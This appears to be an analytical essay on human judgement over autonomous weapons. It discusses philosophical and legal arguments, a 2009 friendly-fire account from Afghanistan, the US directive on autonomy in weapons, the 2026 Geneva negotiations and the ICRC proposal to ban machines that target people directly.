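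The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that people may not delegate the decision to start using lethal force to an automated process, and that a person has to make an informed and considered decision about each life. He would insist on this even if software made fewer mistakes than people, because the software could then advise the person instead of replacing them. But he considers a poorly trained operator little better than an automaton if she has to approve a list of targets as they scroll past, without the time or information to think.

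Asaro compares the decision to due process in court, which he describes as a right to question the rules and how they apply to one's case, and to appeal to human reason. This comparison supports the argument about missing options more than his own conclusion does. The man on the road cannot question anything if the drone has no microphone. A remotely operated drone without one would give him a human judge but no hearing. A robot that asked him questions and passed his answers to a distant officer would give him more due process.

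Lieblich (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* that people who argue this way have not explained why due process should matter in war. His talk to the Geneva meetings, based on work with Eyal Benvenisti, a fellow international lawyer, tries to explain why. The older laws of war treated a conflict as a struggle between whole peoples, in which the individual hardly counted. Most wars are now between strong states and armed groups, often in places with no working government. Lieblich and Benvenisti think fighting in such places is a form of governing, because the attacker decides what happens to people whom nobody else can protect.

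Officials who govern people must exercise discretion, considering each case in light of the purpose of their powers and the interests of the person affected. They may not bind themselves in advance to a rigid rule. Lieblich argues that this is because a person is owed consideration of his own case, and because nobody can foresee a complicated world well enough to make good decisions without adjusting them. He finds the same duty in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires constant care for civilians, and argues that this duty lasts until just before someone pulls the trigger. An autonomous weapon applies rules that people wrote earlier, so whoever launches it has bound his discretion in advance.

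Schmitt and Thurnher would answer that programmers and commanders exercised their discretion beforehand. Lieblich replies that if the commander can foresee exactly what the weapon will do, it is too simple to apply the law of war in a complicated place. If he cannot foresee it, he has not really decided what happens. If he can still adjust the weapon up to the last minute, it is hardly autonomous. Lieblich also rejects programming the weapon to freeze in difficult cases, because recognising a difficult case takes discretion too.

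The dilemma is a good objection to a weapon that searches a town, but a much weaker one to a weapon that attacks radars in a desert, where the law may require only a simple and predictable machine. Lieblich accepts that bullets and shells also act after the last human decision, but the interval is too short for much to change, roughly as with Sparrow's tight leash. He thinks landmines may be unlawful for the same reason as autonomous weapons. He expects autonomous weapons to be more tempting to misuse than mines, because a commander knows that a mine cannot think but may trust a machine that seems to.

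Lieblich's conclusion is conditional on machines lacking "metacognition", the ability to reflect on their own reasoning, which was a safe assumption in 2016. Current AI models can examine a first answer, find a reason to doubt it and ask for more information. A defender of autonomous weapons could therefore say the assumption no longer holds for the best software, though it probably still holds for the small computer in a cheap drone.

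One of the cases he cites for the rule against binding discretion, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, is also less strict than his argument. The British minister had a policy of refusing grants for any item costing less than £25, and the company had bought many gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords ruled against the company in 1970, holding that the minister could keep such a policy as long as he was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Applied to weapons, the ruling would allow decisions in advance if the person affected could still be heard. A drone that cannot take in anything from the man below fails that condition, whether a human or software controls it.

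Lieblich extends the duty, more cautiously, to enemy soldiers. If an army may kill them simply because of their status, there is little discretion to exercise. But the usual moral reason for allowing it is that soldiers are a threat, and somebody has to notice when a soldier no longer is. He adds that a duty to capture would strengthen the need for discretion. Such a duty would also require a weapon, or someone nearby, able to carry out the capture.

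### The humans who would do the judging

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller argues that critics misdescribe both the machine and the soldier. The critics object to machines deciding to kill, but Heller argues that machines decide nothing and only carry out targeting rules that people gave them. In his view, when an autonomous weapon kills, the decision was made by the people who chose what kinds of targets it would attack.

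That is a good answer to anyone who fears that nobody decided. It is a weaker answer to the fifth premise, because those people decided about a kind of target and could not take account of a particular man who drops his hoe, or who would have dropped it if someone had shouted.

Heller's main complaint, which he had already made with Trabucco, is that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier. Here he supports it with decades of psychological research on bias and stress, and he expects autonomous weapons to follow the law of war better than soldiers ever have. He would also replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", in which people check the weapon instead of each attack. A certifier could ask what the weapon will do with people it cannot identify, and refuse to approve it for a town if it can only ignore or kill them. Certification could help address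 the lack of other options, such as detention, but only if certifiers had to ask that question.

The objection he finds most persuasive is that weapons that save soldiers' lives make it easier for democracies to go to war. He points out that most weapons of the last century have had the same effect.

### A Ranger platoon in Khowst

An American officer's account of his own mistake tests both positions. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of Rangers, an elite infantry force, in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), he writes that they were twenty hours into a firefight that would last twenty-seven. They had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, and smoke from a burning ammunition store was drifting up the ridge. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was following them and getting closer. His snipers reported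 seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire.

They fired at the wrong place. One Ranger was shot, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos learned from a panicked radio call that something had gone wrong, and he immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

A human with trained observers, air support and a radio made the decision when force was used, but this did not prevent the mistake. Three sources agreed, but they may not have been independent. The snipers and the gunners may have been looking at the same movement, and men who have just heard that the enemy is close tend to see an enemy. Suppose the chance that the enemy was there began at 50 per cent, and each report was four times as likely if he was there as if he wasn't. Three independent reports would raise the chance to more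 than 98 per cent. If the second and third only echoed the first, it would be 80 per cent. Heller has this kind of error in mind.

Rangers carry radios, so asking the other platoons before the order might have settled who was moving, though such a challenge works only between friendly forces. Once the shooting began, the people under fire could call, and their call presumably stopped it. Two men were wounded and none, by this account, killed. A drone with no radio link could not have received that call, and ten of them sent to the same ridge would have gone on attacking whoever matched their profile. Here the human was most useful after the first shot, which is easy to overlook when picturing a single decision before firing.

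Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but humans should make them. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground, which he thinks requires judgement that computers structurally lack. His own story supports this poorly, because it describes human judgement failing despite every advantage. He is admirably willing to take the blame, but an officer could also take the blame for launching an autonomous weapon. His claim that computers cannot see a child or a broom, only patterns of pixels, is out of date, as is Suchman's claim about common sense.

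His proposal is better than his argument for it. He thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Suppose a tired officer and the software would each approve 10 of every 100 mistaken targets. If both have to agree and their errors are unrelated, only one of the 100 gets through. If each recognises 90 of 100 real enemies, both approve only 81, so the army misses more real targets in exchange for the extra safety. The benefit shrinks if the officer and the software rely on the same misleading reports.

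Ramos also uses the example of a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, to show that soldiers, unlike computers, infer intentions. But even an experienced soldier might not be able to tell through a camera. Soldiers on the spot can call out, or keep people away until someone has checked the place. A lethal-only drone can't do either, and neither can a human watching through it.

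### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The proposed rules differ in which of the three decisions they leave to people. The most permissive is the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it, and that the appropriate level varies with the circumstances. The phrase is still the American position, according to *'A moral red line'?* (2026), an AFP report in Al-Monitor.

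A commander can meet this standard entirely by choosing the weapon and its limits. The directive also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A weapon that cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request new instructions. But a drone that can only watch, ignore or kill may meet all these requirements. The phrase about judgement allows a reviewer to ask whether someone should be able to challenge the people the drone finds, but does not require it.

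The United States prefers such a standard on the grounds that states can apply existing law to their own weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Washington would largely leave individual states to impose controls in line with the law of war. This argument has some force, since the duties of verification and precaution already apply to whoever launches the weapon. But existing law gives little protection to fighters who have not surrendered, and the weapon's inability to capture matters most for them.

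### What states removed from the draft

In 2024 a Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva began drafting elements of a possible agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that limits weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. The group, which works by consensus, adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

The South Korean magazine 한겨레21's article *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) compares that report with the chair's June draft. The draft would have required states to be able to predict, trace and explain what their weapons did, but this requirement was later removed. Russia, India and Israel had objected that some of these terms were unclear, and Turkey had added that nobody can expect absolute predictability from a system that learns. Pakistan replied that it was not asking for absolute predictability, and Italy argued that tracing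 and explaining a weapon's behaviour helps to prevent unintended attacks.

So did a ban on using weapons whose effects the user cannot foresee and limit as the law requires. Israel argued that the law demands only a reasonable assessment based on the information available before an attack, because surprises are common in war. The United States called the ban redundant because another provision already required lawful use. Austria could not understand the objections, since in its view the text restated existing law and had been in the draft for a long time without complaint.

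Two of the other deletions removed limits on the weapon. The June draft would have stopped a weapon from substantially changing its targets or mission without human approval, which would have kept people in control of the target profile. It also listed a cap on the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself. The cap would have restricted less than it seems to, because an exploding quadcopter attacks only once. An army could have sent ten like those near Bakhmut without any of them exceeding a cap of one.

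States also argued about whether to write "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement". The second wording does not require the control to be human, and Portugal and Pakistan were among the states that wanted the first. Pakistan had explained the difference between judgement and control in 2025. Judgement means answering questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the civilian harm would be excessive. Control means being able to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target.

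Pakistan's definition comes closest to covering the missing options, because changing the method of attack could include switching from a strike to a warning or an arrest. But an operator could have full control in Pakistan's sense and still have no alternative to a strike if the drone has no other method. The experts had been disputing the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" since at least the previous September.

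The report's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon could affect which options designers build into these machines. The lawyer Aurel Sari quotes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without an operator intervening. The opening definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025) did not mention loss of life. A robot that could only shout and block a road would now clearly fall outside the definition, which gives designers a reason to build one. A robot with rubber bullets or a Taser is harder to classify, because those weapons sometimes kill.

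Sari is concerned that the definition may be too broad. The December draft covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, whereas the final version covers components "operating together". A sensor in a network might therefore count as part of an autonomous weapon because it could send the weapon a target. By the same reasoning, one might ask whether the network includes anyone who can challenge or detain the target, but the definition lists only identifying, selecting and engaging.

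In August the ICRC had urged states not to weaken the definition, since every other provision depends on it. Human Rights Watch argued in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report fell short of the progress made in the talks but gave states enough to start negotiating a treaty.

### A night in Geneva

At the convention's Review Conference, from 16 to 21 November 2026, states had to decide whether to start negotiations. Support had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported binding rules, according to the title of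 Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty within a year. A group of 50 states, led by Ireland and including France, Germany and Italy, had proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules. Britain did not join the group of 50.

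*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) was written by a supporter of a treaty, but it describes the last night in detail. The majority gave up one term after another to win over Moscow and Washington. A "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed. Delegates in the corridors said that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions to accept any negotiations.

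States agreed to develop a possible accord by 2028. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls this a "significant achievement" but concedes that it might fall short. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), again relaying the Guardian, notes that the convention has produced no new law on weapons for 30 years. Since any party can still block the result, the mandate is unlikely to produce strict rules by 2028 unless Russia or the United States changes its position.

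Even if the majority of states had prevailed, the drone might still have been able only to observe, ignore or kill. States disagreed about whether to negotiate and whether the result would bind them. The elements they had to build on described control in general terms, and a treaty could require human judgement in every attack without requiring that anyone have a milder option.

### What a veto changes

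A rule requiring a person to approve each attack would go further than the American directive. AFP reports that France maintains that a human must remain in the decision-making loop. Wood wants a human to decide whenever a robot would otherwise kill.

A veto could save many people who are surrendering or wounded, because the operator needs no extra equipment to hold fire. It also creates a chance to call a patrol. In the worked example, the veto reduced the loss from 800 to 520, but it did so by allowing strikes that a careful commander would not have left to a machine. It may change nothing for a fighter who would have surrendered if asked, because the operator cannot ask him.

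A veto is also useful only if the operator has enough time to judge each target. If one operator supervises 20 drones and each proposes a target every ten minutes, she has 30 seconds for each decision, including the time to work out which drone sent the proposal. Lieblich mentions the well-documented tendency of people to rely on a computer's recommendations. Asaro's operator, who approves a list as it scrolls past, would satisfy a badly written rule on human judgement.

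A strict version of the rule would forbid a drone to attack people once the enemy had jammed its radio link. Armies turned to autonomous drones largely because of jamming, so the rule would restrict the drones in the very situation they were adopted for. Armies could partly get around this by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, as Russia and Ukraine already do. Nobody can jam these drones, but the cable limits their range and sometimes snags.

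### Leaving people out of the target profile

In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC asks for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and for a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Under the ban, no machine would have to determine whether the man at dusk was carrying a rifle or a hoe, and his safety would not depend on a machine's ability to question him. An attack like the one near Bakhmut that Kokhanovskyy described would be unlawful from the moment of launch. The second rule would also have excluded the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as a target, because a petrol station can become military only through its use.

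The proposal goes beyond what the experts agreed in September. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for states to revisit the proposal. The ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog published the article on 3 December, less than two weeks after the Review Conference. It argues for a specific prohibition on anti-personnel weapons, which a general promise of human control would not provide.

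The ban would not protect everyone who needs an intermediate response. People inside a tank may want to surrender, and a civilian may be beside a truck. The ban would also not cover remotely operated drones, whose operators cannot detain anyone either, and armies would probably buy more of those. Opponents can add that an army forbidden to send an autonomous drone against a trench may shell it instead, which would give the men inside no better chance to surrender.

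The wording of a ban matters for machines that can do more than observe, ignore or kill. A ban on targeting humans directly might also cover a robot that chose by itself whom to stop with pepper spray. Brehm would welcome that, while Welsh would see it as outlawing machines that could take prisoners. A narrower ban on machines that select people to kill would leave designers free to develop such machines, but an army could then add a gun to a robot that already selects people by itself.

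States have adopted a similar rule before. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines bans mines that explode when a person comes near or touches them, but leaves anti-tank mines legal. Its supporters negotiated it outside the convention in Geneva because talks there, which required consensus, had produced only weak limits. Løvold thinks supporters of rules on autonomous weapons will now have to negotiate elsewhere too. More than 160 states joined the mine treaty, but not the United States, Russia or China. Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, five European states that border Russia have left the treaty, saying they may need the mines to defend themselves.
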